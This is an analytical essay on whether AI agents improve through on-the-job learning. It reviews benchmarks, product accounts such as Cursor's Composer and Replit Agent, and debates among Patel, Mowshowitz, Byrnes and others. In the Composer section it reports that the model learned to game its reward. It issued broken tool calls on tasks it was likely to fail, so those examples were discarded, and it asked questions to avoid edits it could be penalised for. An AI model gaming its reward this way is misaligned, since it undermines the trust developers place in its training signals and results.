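Complete records worked better than summaries for Kimi K3, probably because the agent could go back to them when a conclusion turned out to be wrong. In a game about combining ingredients to make gems, one agent wrote itself a rule against many combinations after a single one failed, and the rule excluded a combination that would have worked. Agents also learned more slowly when the visible details of a game changed, which tended to affect the weaker models most.

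Epoch AI's *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)* uses an obscure board game that takes an experienced person two to four hours. The agent plays it ten times, taking notes, and is scored out of 21 objectives on the better of its last two games. The control is a run of just two games in which the agent has to score as high as it can immediately. Both scores are the better of two games, so luck helps them equally. The control's second game can benefit from its first, so the comparison may understate learning.

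In July 2026, eight extra games of practice either made no measurable difference to scores or lowered them. By October, practice raised Opus 5.5's score by five objectives in one setting, and other leading models' scores by two or three. This is the clearest sign in any of these tests that newer models learn better from their own notes. But changing how much text builds up before the harness summarises it could alone move some models' scores by one to three objectives. Running 18 games instead of 10 added little.

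A single discovery can also raise a score sharply. GPT-6 Astra's score jumped when it found a card that bypasses much of the game's planning, and Epoch AI then banned the card. The best human player had used the same trick, so the agent had learned something real about the game, but it may not have been useful anywhere else. Because every game is the same five-day scenario, the benchmark doesn't measure whether the agent would learn a second board game any faster.

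### When the later jobs are simply hard

*Continual Learning Exam* looks most like a career. Its 120 tasks cover 89 professional roles, and each task has five levels, with each level a new assignment in the same role. An agent must pass one level to reach the next. The best system, Claude Code with Opus 5, passed 47.7% of all levels and all five levels in 23.3% of the tasks.

These figures sound like evidence that agents can't sustain learning, but an agent that learned nothing could produce almost the same ones. Suppose it has a 75% chance of passing any level it reaches. The chance of passing all five is 0.75⁵, or about 24%. The share of levels it clears is

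$$\frac{0.75 + 0.75^2 + 0.75^3 + 0.75^4 + 0.75^5}{5} \approx 46\%$$

So the low scores may reflect little more than the difficulty of five consecutive assignments. They don't rule out learning, because the pass rate might have been even lower without experience as the work got harder. To find out whether experience helped, a tester would have to start the agent at each level with the necessary files but without its earlier experience.

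The main experiment compares letting an agent submit once per level with letting it revise after feedback on a failed attempt. Revision raised the share of levels cleared by a median of 5.3 points across 17 systems. That gain came from another attempt at the same assignment with help from the grader, so it doesn't show that one assignment helped with the next.

### What durable learning would look like

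Suppose a tester follows the invoice agent through several hundred jobs and starts a new session before each test. The table gives invented accuracy scores for an agent whose learning lasts and transfers. Each control score is an average of several runs.

| Test | No experience | Own experience | Another company's experience |
|---|---|---|---|
| After 20 jobs, new suppliers | 80 | 82 | 80 |
| After 200 jobs, new suppliers | 80 | 90 | 81 |
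| Just after a change in payment rules | 78 | 75 | 77 |
| 50 jobs after the change | 78 | 89 | 78 |
| Old kinds of invoice, again | 80 | 90 | 81 |

The agent improves more after 200 jobs than after 20, even with suppliers it has never dealt with, so it hasn't just memorised past invoices. Another company's notes barely help, so the benefit comes from relevant lessons rather than from having more text to read. When the payment rules change, some old lessons mislead the agent, and its score briefly falls below the control's. The agent then recovers without getting worse at older kinds of work.

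The gain should also remain when the control gets more time and access to the company's old files. If it disappears when the control gets more time, experience only made the agent faster, as it did for most of Qin and colleagues' agents. If it disappears when the control gets the old files, the agent was mainly carrying data forward, as in much of the sales task. No published test has shown this whole pattern in one agent.

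## Checking who directed the improvement

An agent could show that whole pattern and still depend on a person at every step. Suppose an accountant reads all the invoice agent's decisions, explains each mistake and deletes any note that looks wrong. The agent writes the lessons and its score rises, so this is on-the-job improvement. But the improvement would stop if the accountant left, which would disappoint a buyer who expected the agent to direct it.

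### Five questions about each change

For every lasting change to an agent, an auditor can ask who or what noticed the fault, supplied the feedback, proposed the fix, tested it and approved it. Each answer might be the agent, a person, another model or a record such as a bank ledger. The table lists the answers for four invented changes to the invoice agent.

| Change | Noticed the fault | Supplied feedback | Proposed the fix | Tested it | Approved it |
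|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Check partial deliveries against the delivery record | Accountant | Accountant | Agent | Nobody | Nobody |
| Look for an earlier payment before approving | Agent | Bank ledger | Agent | Agent | Agent |
| Use the exchange rate on the invoice date | Accountant | Accountant | Accountant | Accountant | Accountant |
| New weights in month four | Vendor's staff | Many customers | Training program | Vendor's test suite | Vendor's staff |

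Only the check for earlier payments was self-directed. The agent compared its approvals with the ledger, saw that it had paid one supplier twice, wrote the check, tried it on last month's invoices and kept it. The partial-delivery rule still counts as on-the-job improvement, but the agent didn't find the fault that the rule addresses, and the harness saved the rule automatically. An auditor should record that nobody approved the rule, since the agent didn't decide to keep it.

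The testing column matters because agents are bad at noticing what their own changes break. In *Agentic Harness Engineering*, an automated loop edits a harness and predicts each edit's effect, and the next round of tasks tests the prediction. The loop reliably predicted which failures its edits would fix, but it did not foresee the new failures they would cause. The invoice agent might confirm that its check catches duplicate payments but miss that the check now blocks the monthly rent, which is always the same amount.

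In *VeRO*, Ursekar, Shanker and colleagues (2026) studied 105 runs in which coding agents tried to improve other agents. The coding agents explored few different ideas and strongly preferred rewording prompts to changing how the other agents worked. So if an agent's history includes a redesigned workflow, it's worth asking whether a person suggested it.

To measure how much each kind of change contributed, rather than just count the changes, the auditor can switch off each kind in turn, as with the agent's notes. Suppose the invoice agent scores 90 with everything on, 88 without its self-directed changes and 82 without those the accountant directed. Most of the improvement then depended on the accountant. *Agentic Harness Engineering* also found that changes to a harness interact, so the two losses needn't add up to the total gain.

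### Learning with and without a teacher

If outside feedback matters a lot, an agent that relies on its own feedback should improve less. Zhong, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *SkillLearnBench* on 100 variants of 20 tasks, such as filling in court forms and checking software for known security flaws. They chose tasks that an agent usually failed unaided but could do with instructions written by a person. A model saw one variant of each task and wrote skills for that task. A separate agent, always running Claude Sonnet 4.6, then used those skills on every variant.

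They compared four ways of writing the skills, each with six models. The averages were:

| Method | How the model writes the skills | Tasks solved (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No skills | – | 10.2 |
| One-shot | Writes them once | 30.4 |
| Self-feedback | Tries them, reviews its own attempt and revises | 31.1 |
| Teacher feedback | After a failed attempt, questions a simulated expert and revises | 27.5 |
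| Skill Creator | Follows a multi-step procedure from Anthropic | 27.3 |
| Human-written skills | – | 74.5 |

The teacher did better than self-feedback with four of the six models, including all three Claude models. Self-feedback still has a slightly higher average because two Gemini models did much worse with a teacher. The agent solved 38.0% of the tasks using skills that Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote with self-feedback, and 17.8% using those it wrote with a teacher. The agent also used only 41% of the skills that this model wrote with a teacher, compared with 75% of those it wrote alone, so much of the teacher's advice could not affect the results.

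The source of feedback mattered more over several rounds. Zhong and colleagues ran both methods for four rounds with Sonnet 4.6 on office tasks. With self-feedback, accuracy rose after the first revision and then fell sharply. The skills covered no more of the necessary steps than before, and the agent drifted further from a correct way of working. With a teacher, accuracy kept rising through the fourth round. Self-feedback probably did worse because rereading a failed attempt gives the model no new information about the right procedure.

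This is weak evidence for a general rule because it comes from one model and three tasks. The teacher could also consult the human-written skills, so the experiment shows that an expert's knowledge can pass into an agent's skills through conversation. An accountant who only clicks "reject" gives the agent far less knowledge.

Learned skills helped most on tasks with a fixed procedure. The agent solved none of the office tasks without skills and between 31% and 54% with them, depending on the method. In the utilities category, which has only two tasks, including sorting a folder of messy files, all four methods lowered the agent's success rate, from 16.7% without skills to between 4.2% and 15.3% with them. Zhong and colleagues suggest that a rigid skill gets in the way when a task is open-ended or doesn't match the learned template. But human-written skills raised the success rate in the same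 category to 65%, so written instructions can help there, and the ones the models wrote were poor.

More examples didn't lead to better skills either. When Sonnet 4.6 wrote skills for the office tasks in one pass, the skills solved 56.7% of the tasks if it had seen one variant, 23.3% if it had seen three and 27.8% if it had seen five. It seems to have written broader, vaguer instructions to cover all the variants. An invoice agent that waits for more cases before writing a rule could also make the rule too vague.

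### Failures that teach the wrong lesson

*The Limits of Prompt-Based Self-Improvement in Language Model Agents*, a Carnegie Mellon master's thesis (Hu, 2026), studied agents that see each task only once, as they often do in real work. Hu started from ACE, the playbook method, and gave the part that writes the lessons its own memory, so that in principle it could learn which kinds of lesson are worth writing. Hu tried two versions, one of which had first practised by retrying tasks. On AppWorld, neither reliably beat the corresponding ordinary version of ACE. With a smaller model, the added memory produced a much longer playbook and a lower score. Giving the agent more control over its own learning brought no clear benefit in these tests.

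Hu then ran ACE on Toolathlon, a harder benchmark whose tasks have less in common, and found no consistent improvement over an agent that didn't adapt. To see what the agents could have learned, Hu built an automated process to examine 74 frequently failed tasks. It found problems with the benchmark in all 74 and evidence of a mistake by the agent in only 35. Because these tasks were chosen for their failures, they don't show how common such problems are in the whole benchmark. But on the other 39, an agent that learned from its low score may have been responding to a flaw in the benchmark rather than a mistake of its own.

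The same thing can happen in an office. If a clerk types 10 chairs into a purchase order instead of 100, the invoice agent will flag the supplier's correct invoice and the accountant will overrule the agent. The agent might then conclude that it should trust invoices over purchase orders. So an auditor should check whether the fault was the agent's, as well as who noticed it.

### An intern's second day

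*The Agent's First Day* (Fu, Mei and colleagues, 2026) tests agents as office interns with a benchmark called Trainee-Bench. Each agent gets two to six tasks in a simulated workday, such as auditing transactions or planning an advertising campaign, and a meeting sometimes interrupts the work. The instructions leave out essential information, so the agent has to search files or ask simulated colleagues for it.

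To test learning, they ran 50 scenarios over two days. The second day had the same kinds of task in the same order, but with different details. After the first day, the agent learned which steps it had missed and wrote itself lessons. These are the average shares of steps completed:

| Model | Tasks | Day 1 | Day 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | All | 0.42 | 0.36 |
| GPT-4o | Easy | 0.61 | 0.50 |
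| GPT-4o | Hard | 0.20 | 0.24 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | All | 0.36 | 0.33 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Easy | 0.40 | 0.28 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Hard | 0.21 | 0.24 |

Fu and colleagues found that the agent often failed at a different step on the second day, so the lesson from the first day didn't apply. On easy tasks it had made few mistakes, and the few lessons it drew could mislead it. These explanations are plausible, but the experiment has no stateless control for the second day, so some of the decline could come from chance differences between the two days' tasks.

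On a set of hard tasks, GPT-4o improved much more with a person's help than by learning from its own experience. It scored 0.24 alone, 0.28 after several rounds of learning from its own experience, and 0.83 with increasingly detailed human hints about how to approach the work. A good hint gives away part of the answer, so the comparison isn't fair. But the results show that GPT-4o could do most of the work once someone had told it what to look for, and that its main weakness was finding this out for itself.

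Both models were old by the time of the study, and a current agent might explore much better. Newer models differed widely in the part of the benchmark that tested single days without learning. Gemini 3 Flash made 232 tool calls per scenario and completed 35% of its tasks, while GLM-5 made 79 and completed 45%, so exploring well takes more than trying more things.

### Products that change with use

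Several companies now use live work to update their products. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes Composer, the model in the coding tool Cursor. The teaching site Daily Dose of Data Science dates their method to March 2026. Shopify has described an agent that answers merchants' questions about their stores by querying the company's database. ZenML's *Closing the Loop* (2026) summarises an account by Replit, whose agent builds apps for people who mostly don't write code. Google's *Introducing Stitch Loop* announces an agent that watches a customer's app and keeps proposing improvements to it.

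| Product | What changes | How often | Who approves | What the company reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Composer | Weights | Up to every five hours | Cursor, after automatic tests | User behaviour and speed |
| Shopify's agent | Weights | Daily training | Not stated | Cost and speed, but no quality score |
| Replit Agent | Prompts, tools and harness code | Nightly | Engineers | One repaired fault, without figures |
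| Stitch Loop | The customer's app, and the agent's later suggestions | Continuously | The customer | No results yet |

Cursor updates Composer by turning billions of tokens of user interactions into rewards and adjusting the model's weights. It then tests the new version and deploys it if it finds no serious decline. In Sequoia Capital's *Continual Learning*, Arjun Karanam, a co-founder of Trajectory, which sells tools for this kind of training, explains why companies prefer rewards based on users' actions to thumbs-up ratings. Programmers tend to accept everything an agent writes and discover the damage several changes later, so their edits, undos and retries are better evidence of what went wrong.

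In a comparison between versions of Composer 1.5, the agent's edits survived in users' code 2.28% more often, users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied replies, and delays fell by 10.3%. These improvements are small, although they were measured with real users. The post gives no sample size or range of uncertainty.

Composer also learned two tricks for avoiding penalties. Cursor had been discarding any example with an invalid tool call, so the model began issuing broken calls on tasks it was likely to fail. Later it learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it couldn't lose points for code it hadn't written. Cursor's staff changed the reward both times. Jackson and colleagues argue that real users are harder to fool than a simulated test and that each trick amounts to a bug report. They may be right, but someone still has to act on the report. Users supplied the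 feedback and a training program calculated the change, while Cursor's staff chose the goal and repaired it when it went wrong.

**Shopify's agent** directs even less of its own improvement. People write a scoring guide, and two product experts check it by separately scoring 25 random conversations. If they often disagree, the team rewrites the guide. A model uses the guide to score live conversations. When one scores badly, several leading models criticise it, another model merges their criticisms into a hint, and the agent tries again with the hint. Successful retries become training material, and human annotators correct the rest. Each day, Shopify trains the agent's model on new examples, along with old ones to limit forgetting.

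The process starts from the agent's own failures, but people and stronger models make the repairs. Shopify says the result is better than a leading general model, and estimates that serving it costs about $1 million a year instead of $27 million. Most of that saving comes from using a smaller model, and the reported speed gains come from compressing its instructions. None of these figures measures how much the agent improves from month to month.

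Replit Agent's improvement loop comes closer to self-direction, because agents find faults and draft the fixes. They group records of failed sessions, propose a change to the prompts, tools or code, test it and recommend whether to ship it. In one case, they found that Replit Agent's working environment was sometimes set up incorrectly in new sessions. They wrote a patch and a test, and engineers approved the change the same day. According to ZenML, user sentiment then recovered.

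Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, made a stronger claim in a conference interview quoted in CEOInterviews' *Amjad Masad on self-improving AI*. He described an internal agent that analyses every night's sessions, changes the prompts and tests the changes live with users, and he called the process "autonomous now". But ZenML and Plushcap's *June 2026 Summaries* (2026), both summarising Replit's June 2026 post, report that people choose which faults to pursue and approve every launch. These accounts could both be accurate if the loop can start a trial by itself but needs an engineer's approval to release the change to everyone. A buyer who heard only the interview would still be misled about who is in charge. Anthropic's *Evaluating and improving Replit Agent at scale* (2026), a conference session page, advertises "compounding overnight gains" but gives no measurements of them.

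Google's Stitch Loop agent mainly improves its customers' products. It studies live data, suggests changes, writes the code and waits for the customer to approve it. Then it uses the results to improve its next suggestions. Only that last step could make the agent itself better. An app's sales might rise for months because of the agent's work even if its suggestions never improved.

### Is a five-hourly checkpoint a model release?

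A checkpoint is a saved set of weights. If Cursor deployed a new one every five hours, it would ship 144 in a 30-day month, all under the same product name. The claim under test excludes new model releases, so it matters whether these checkpoints count as releases.

In the technical sense they do. A company trains new weights on its own computers, tests them and gives them to every user. Version numbers also don't reliably show how much a model has changed. Cursor released Composer 2.5 as a new model, although it started from the same open-source weights as Composer 2.

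If every change of weights counted as a release, an agent that learns by changing its weights could never meet the condition of improving without one. As with self-written playbooks, the test is whether the agent's own work produced the change. For a checkpoint, that depends on whose experience it was trained on.

For a single customer, a Composer checkpoint is therefore a model release, because almost all of its training data comes from other people's sessions. The customer's agent would improve just as much if it did no work all week. Cursor could check this by training one checkpoint with that customer's data and one without, then comparing them on the customer's work. An agent that trains its own add-on from one user's jobs, as MetaClaw does, could more easily show that its own work caused the improvement.

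If "the agent" means Composer as a whole, across all its users, the checkpoint counts as on-the-job improvement because Composer's own work produced the data. The improvement isn't self-directed, since Cursor decides what to reward. People who make claims about products like this should say whether they mean the model all users share or a single company's agent, because a company that expects its agent to learn the company's habits will get little from a model that learns everyone's average habits.

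### A learning agent against a frozen copy

These products and their users all changed in several ways at once. To find out how much an agent gains from its own work, a company would have to run it for months beside a copy that doesn't learn.

Suppose a company starts three identical copies of the invoice agent. The first learns from its work, the second never changes, and the third doesn't learn by itself, but staff update its instructions as they would for any other software. For six months, the system sends each new invoice to one of the three at random, and only the copy that handled an invoice receives the correction. Comparing the first copy with the third would show whether learning works better than ordinary maintenance.

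This design deals with several problems that spoil a simple comparison between January and June:

- **Users get better.** Over six months, accountants learn how to word a request and which mistakes to look for. If the same accountants work with all three copies without knowing which is which, their growing skill helps each copy equally.
- **The work changes.** In the talk for Sequoia Capital, Karanam notes that people ask for harder things as models improve. Random assignment gives every copy the same mix of work.
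- **The model changes.** A provider may update a model without telling its customers. The company should fix the model version or, if it can't, switch all three copies on the same day. This could easily matter more than learning. Catasta (2026), in *ViBench 2.0*, reports that across three releases of one model family, the share of app-building attempts that produced a fully working product rose from 3% to 53%.
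- **The rules change.** When the company adopts a new payment policy, every copy should receive the document. Otherwise the frozen copy would fall behind on things that any new employee would be told.

Accountants won't notice every mistake, so independent reviewers should also check a random sample of each copy's decisions. To have a four-in-five chance of detecting a real difference between accuracy rates $p_1$ and $p_2$, at the usual 5% significance level, each copy needs roughly

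$$n \approx 7.84 \times \frac{p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)}{(p_2 - p_1)^2}$$

checked invoices. That is about 200 if the learning copy scores 90% and the frozen one 80%, but about 3,200 if they score 92% and 90%. The true numbers would be somewhat higher because invoices from the same supplier resemble each other. Even so, a large company could manage this.

None of the product accounts above reports such an experiment. The closest published work is *Echo* (Dong, Liang and colleagues, 2026), a study of a code-completion tool that more than 10,000 people at Tencent Cloud use each day. After the tool suggests code, the system records what the programmer finally leaves in the file and uses it as a training example. Over five months, the share of suggestions that programmers accepted rose from 25.7% to 35.7%.

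But that rise doesn't measure accumulating experience. The main training set stayed at 50,000 examples, while engineers kept improving how they extracted, rewrote and filtered them. The programmers also had five months to get used to the tool. In a separate test, quality did improve as the training set grew from 30,000 to 200,000 examples, but it was measured on a fixed set of Python problems, not live work.

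Dong and colleagues also compared the old and new models on users outside the company. The old model had not learned from use, so it served as a kind of frozen copy. Users accepted 25.0% of its suggestions and 37.6% of the new model's. A model can raise its acceptance rate by making no suggestion when its confidence is low, and the new model was trained to do this. But the tool's share of all code written also rose, from 36.1% to 40.6%, so the improvement did not come only from withholding suggestions. Dong and colleagues don't report whether the two models ran at the same time or whether users were randomly assigned to them. The tool also only completes code and doesn't use other software to carry out tasks, so the result may not apply to agents.

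Cursor and Replit could come closer with the tests they already run. Replit tests most changes on some of its users, but such tests usually compare a change with the previous version. Ten changes that each help by 1% may not add up to 10%, because a later change can undo an earlier one. Keeping a small random group of users on one fixed version for six months would measure the combined effect. Those users would have an increasingly outdated product, which may be one reason companies don't publish such comparisons.

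## Deciding whether competent work depends on learning on the job

Even a large gain over a frozen copy wouldn't show that the work requires learning. An agent might score 94 with experience and 90 without it, when the company would have accepted 88. Learning on the job is necessary only if a stateless agent keeps falling short of what the job requires, no matter how good the model is or how complete the files are. So far, there are few experiments on whether any work is like that, so people have mostly argued from examples.

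### What gets lost when a session ends

Dwarkesh Patel made the best-known case that much office work is like that in June 2025. Patel (2025), in *Why I don’t think AGI is right around the corner*, wrote that people are useful mainly because they build up context, examine their failures and pick up small improvements with practice, more than because of raw intelligence. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, roughly means AI that can do any mental work a person can.)

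He had spent over a hundred hours building tools to tidy transcripts, choose clips and help write essays, and rated the results five out of ten. When he wrote an essay with a model, its suggestions for the first four paragraphs were bad. They became good after he rewrote a paragraph and showed the model the new version, but the next session started from nothing. He compares this to a saxophone class where nobody would learn to play, because each student makes one attempt and leaves, and the next has only written notes on what went wrong.

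Zvi Mowshowitz replied in *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning* that the essay problem has a simple fix. If a few rewritten paragraphs teach the model Patel's style, Patel can save some and load them at the start of every session. Mowshowitz is right about this example because the improvement came from in-context learning, and putting the text back in context restores it.

This fix becomes harder to use as the text grows. *Prosaic Continual Learning*, a post about relying on notes and frequent new models, describes a hypothetical agent with a million-token context window. A typical task takes up half the window, and the agent writes 1,000 tokens of notes after each one. At ten tasks a day, the notes fill the other half in 50 days. Six months of work would produce about 1.8 million tokens of notes, so the agent would have to search or summarise them.

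Patel expects summaries to be brittle outside software engineering, where most of the work is already text. Even in software engineering, he found that Claude Code would undo an optimisation the two of them had worked hard on, because the summary of the session left out the reason for it. Mowshowitz suggests putting the reason in a comment beside the code, as human programmers do, though he hadn't checked whether this works. A comment could only help with lessons that somebody can put into words. He answers the saxophone example by saying that he could write a program that makes a robot play the instrument. The robot would then be able to play only because the programmer had done the learning.

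Mowshowitz's stronger point is that training people takes a lot of effort. In many jobs, new employees cost more than they bring in for years, and senior people spend much of their time training them. He cites an estimate by Claude Opus, which he finds reasonable, that people spend an hour learning for every two hours they work, and do a little under half of that learning on the job. Patel's hundred hours come to about two and a half working weeks, spread over several tools. A fair comparison would give an agent as much supervision as a new editor gets in six months. Companies seldom try this because a better model may arrive before they benefit from the effort.

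In a reply included with Dwarkesh Podcast's (2025) copy of the essay, AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt says he thinks some fine-tuning and a little reinforcement learning would solve Patel's podcasting problems. He says people learn at work mostly by noticing that something went well or badly and adjusting. He thinks an AI could do the same, though current ones are worse at judging their own work and learn less from each example, which he considers differences of degree rather than kind.

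Greenblatt also thought that something other than learning was holding models back on most useful tasks. In mid-2025, models couldn't match a software engineer who had three hours, and an agent that does worse than a competent person on their first day has a problem that experience may not fix. Models have since improved a great deal. With other weaknesses gone, a lack of experience is more likely to be what holds an agent back, but a better model also needs less experience, as GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.8 showed on EdgeBench.

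In his reply to Patel, *Contra Dwarkesh on Continual Learning*, Nathan Lambert argues that continual learning as Patel describes it doesn't matter for the current path of AI progress. He expects someone to solve it eventually, but thinks the result will be a new type of AI, separate from the steady improvement of language models. In his view, AI can become far more capable and valuable without learning as people do. Lambert could be right about all of this even if no agent can replace Patel's editor. His argument is a reason to doubt that continual learning is a bottleneck on AI progress in general, but it provides little evidence about whether any particular job requires it.

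### Work that nobody can rehearse

By June 2026, Patel had a different argument. In *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, he begins by asking why AI had improved much more slowly at using a computer than at coding or mathematics, even though it is easy to check whether a computer task, such as ordering a parcel, was completed.

Patel thinks an underrated reason is that a task also has to be "grindable", meaning a developer can run many attempts from the same starting point. To train a model to add a feature to a program, a developer makes a thousand copies of the program and lets a thousand agents try. Nobody can send a thousand agents through Amazon's checkout, because Amazon would detect and block them. Developers can build imitations of popular websites, but this took a lot of labour when he was writing. He expects rapid progress once AI can build the imitations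 itself.

Some work can't be learned from an imitation of it. Patel's examples include building a business, winning court cases and helping a candidate win an election. Results may take months or years, and nobody can rerun an election a thousand times with different speeches to see which decision mattered. An agent would have to learn such work from a few real, ambiguous events. Even invoice work includes some events that can't be repeated. A developer can replay a stored invoice as often as necessary, but a supplier angry about a late payment will react to the agent's apology only once.

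Patel describes the opposing view that training on millions of varied tasks produces general problem-solving skill, including the ability to learn within a session. The training is hugely inefficient, but the developer pays for it once and spreads the cost over billions of sessions. People often say a new employee isn't productive for six months. On this view, if those six months fit into a context window, an agent can learn on the job without changing its weights.

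Against this, Patel quotes Dario Amodei's remark that a model may get worse if people use it with longer contexts than it was trained on. Patel infers that training on short tasks may not prepare a model for long ones, though he admits he may be reading too much into the remark. The remark is weak evidence, since Amodei was explaining a specific technical problem that longer training contexts might fix.

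The fact that a job can't be rehearsed also doesn't prove that an agent would need more than notes to learn it. Patel asks what training environment could make an AI as good as Elon Musk at building a rocket company. But Musk hadn't built one before SpaceX either. He started with what he knew from other work and reading, and learned the rest over the following years. A lab could hope to supply the general ability through training and leave the rest to notes and a long context. Patel's examples therefore show only that an agent in these jobs must take in new information as it goes.

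Patel thinks they wouldn't be, for two main reasons. The first is that a model can't keep adding to its working record of past text as it learns from more users. The second is that people compress what they learn, which helps them generalise. The first reason applies to a developer that wants one model to learn from everybody, but an agent that edits one channel has to remember only that channel, which is a much smaller problem. The second reason is better, but experiments so far give it limited support. In one simulated office, Kimi's weight training helped with files that its rules alone hadn't fixed.

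He also calls it a waste that 30% to 50% of a lab's computing power goes to serving users and teaches the model almost nothing. The most useful information, such as what organisations really want and which mistakes the model makes when working for them, appears only when the model is in use. This is a good reason for companies to want on-the-job learning, but it isn't evidence that a job is impossible without it, because a company can also record what it finds out and give the file to an agent that has never worked there.

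When Patel wrote an earlier essay, *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, labs were paying for environments that teach models to use a web browser or build a financial model in Excel. He argued that this training is pointless if models will soon learn as people do, and can't be enough if they won't. Every worker, he reasoned, does a hundred things a day that call for judgment and local context, and these tasks change from day to day, so no fixed set of skills covers even one job. His argument leaves out the possibility the labs are betting on, that practising many specific skills also makes a model better at picking up new ones in context.

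### Concepts that are missing from the training data

In *You can't imitation learn how to continual learn*, Steven Byrnes, another AI safety researcher, makes a more technical argument against relying on context. He uses "imitation learning" to mean training a model to predict what a demonstrator will do next. Language models get most of their initial training this way, with human writers as the demonstrators.

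Byrnes imagines a model that learns to predict another AI system's moves as that system learns the video game Breakout over a million rounds. The system starts with random play and improves by changing its own weights after each round. After this training, we freeze the imitating model's weights. It might copy a beginner or an expert well, but to copy the process of improving, it would have to reproduce, with fixed weights, the effect of a million weight changes in another network. Byrnes thinks this is impossible in practice. Likewise, a language model might imitate Joe today, or Joe after a month of studying a new branch of mathematics, but not how Joe learns during that month.

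Byrnes argues that a language model can't make up for a lack of learning by writing notes to itself. In his thought experiment, a model is trained on data with no linear algebra, then given several textbooks on the subject in its context window. He predicts that it couldn't answer hard questions that go beyond the books. Understanding eigenvectors requires understanding matrices, which in turn requires other ideas. The model produces each token by passing the text through a fixed number of layers, and it has to work up through those ideas again for every token. A person who studies for weeks changes as she reads, so a sentence that meant nothing on Monday makes sense by Friday, whereas the textbooks and the model's own notes stay unfamiliar to the model.

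One commenter disputes the last step, arguing that a model could write an explanation suited to how it reads, such as an analogy to something it already knows, which later passes could take in quickly. Training by reward could make models better at writing such explanations and at noticing when one has failed. Another commenter found Byrnes more convincing, because developing many new concepts within a few layers looks extremely inefficient. Nobody has run the linear algebra experiment. In Li and colleagues' games with hidden rules, agents did learn new rules from records of past play, but each game had only a few rules, and they didn't build on one another as the concepts in a branch of mathematics do.

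Even if Byrnes is right, his argument applies to little ordinary work. He thinks language models do well as long as they stay within concepts from their training. An invoice agent already has the concepts of a partial delivery and a credit note, and has to learn only how one company treats them. His most relevant workplace example of work that goes beyond those concepts is a large private codebase with many interlocking oddities that aren't documented anywhere on the internet. Research in a new field is another. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* points out that AI's skill at AI research will at first rely on a large body of human writing about current methods, and that no such writing will exist for techniques AI has just discovered.

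The argument also doesn't rule out learning through changes to the weights. A commenter brought up Doc-to-LoRA, a Sakana AI method in which one network generates a LoRA add-on for another from a document. Byrnes doesn't count this as real continual learning, by which he means open-ended learning that can take a system from beginner to expert. He expects somebody to eventually invent a separate learning algorithm that can do that.

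Scott Alexander takes up this last possibility in *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, on his blog Astral Codex Ten. He doesn't name Byrnes, but readers commenting on Astral Codex Ten connected the two. Suppose AGI does need a new kind of system. Alexander estimates the wait with Lindy's law, a rule of thumb that something which has lasted *s* years will probably last about as long again. In its simplest form, the chance that it ends within the next *x* years is

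$$P = \frac{x}{s + x}$$

The transformer, the design behind today's language models, is nine years old. From its age, Alexander estimates a 50% chance of an equally important advance within nine years and a 25% chance within three. For an advance as big as deep learning, which he dates to 2010, he estimates a 25% chance within about five years. He adds that labs already have the computers to scale up a new design quickly and would start looking for one in earnest if language models stopped improving.

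This is a good answer to anyone who thinks a missing ability puts AGI safely in the distant future, because it holds even if the ability is both missing and necessary. The calculation is also generous, because it assumes that the next advance as important as the transformer will involve continual learning, and it might not.

### How many examples a lesson takes

Some critics think continual learning is the wrong thing to worry about. An agent could update its weights every night and still be useless if it needed thousands of examples to learn each lesson. One reader of Astral Codex Ten worked out what it would be like to employ an agent that learns 100 times more slowly than a person. You would have to show it a task 500 to 1,000 times instead of 5 to 10, and correct a mistake 200 times before the agent stopped making it.

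Patel makes this objection most fully in *The data black hole at the center of AI*, also from June 2026. He estimates that a person takes in about 200 million tokens of language before adulthood, while leading models train on tens to hundreds of trillions. He calls this close to a millionfold difference, though at the low end of that range it is nearer to a hundred thousandfold. He argues that evolution can't explain the gap, because the human genome holds about 3 gigabytes and a large model takes up terabytes. He also argues that the sights and sounds people take in can't explain it, because people born blind or deaf are just as intelligent.

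Larger models learn more from each example, but by Patel's calculation this can't close the gap. The calculation uses a formula from the 2022 Chinchilla study, which relates a model's prediction error *L* to its number of weights *N* and its number of training tokens *D*:

$$L = E + \frac{A}{N^{0.34}} + \frac{B}{D^{0.28}}$$

If a developer has divided a fixed computing budget in the best way between size and data, the middle term is about 0.82 times the last one. An infinitely large model would have no middle term. The last term could then grow by 82% without raising the error, which means the model could manage with less data by a factor of

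$$1.82^{1/0.28} \approx 8.5$$

Patel rounds this to ten, which is far less than a hundred thousand, so he concludes that people must be on a different curve. But the formula describes how well a model predicts text after training from scratch. It may be a poor guide to how many examples a trained model needs to learn one company's habits.

Patel then argues that whether the inefficiency matters depends on the job. Most of what an accountant or analyst does is common, so a lab can afford to spend heavily on training for it and sell the result to everyone. Trenton Bricken, a researcher at Anthropic, had gone further on Patel's podcast in 2025, saying that even if AI stopped improving, companies could collect data on each kind of white-collar task and automate them all within five years. Patel replied that without continual learning, less than a quarter of white-collar employment would disappear.

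The millionfold figure also applies only to training. An agent can often learn from a single example in its context window, as GPT-5.2 did with the backup rule in MetaClaw's simulated office. It can therefore learn simple lessons quickly in context and deeper ones slowly through training. Neither method works for lessons that are too subtle to put in a note and too rare for training. Work that depends on such lessons is the most plausible kind to require a better way of learning on the job, and it is a narrower class than "white-collar work".

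### What Amodei and Douglas expected

Ilya Sutskever's agreement with Patel fits his wider view of the field. According to *Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview* (2025), he called 2020 to 2025 an age of scaling and predicted another age of research from 2026.

In August 2025 Amodei suggested that continual learning might be easier than it looks, but the remark that Transformer quotes gives no details of Anthropic's evidence. By February 2026 he was putting more weight on doing without continual learning. In Mowshowitz's summary, *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Dario Amodei*, Amodei says that in-context learning falls somewhere between a person's short-term and long-term learning, and that the lack of human-style learners probably doesn't matter. Mowshowitz adds the practical objection that whatever a model learned on the fly might disappear when its replacement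 arrived two months later.

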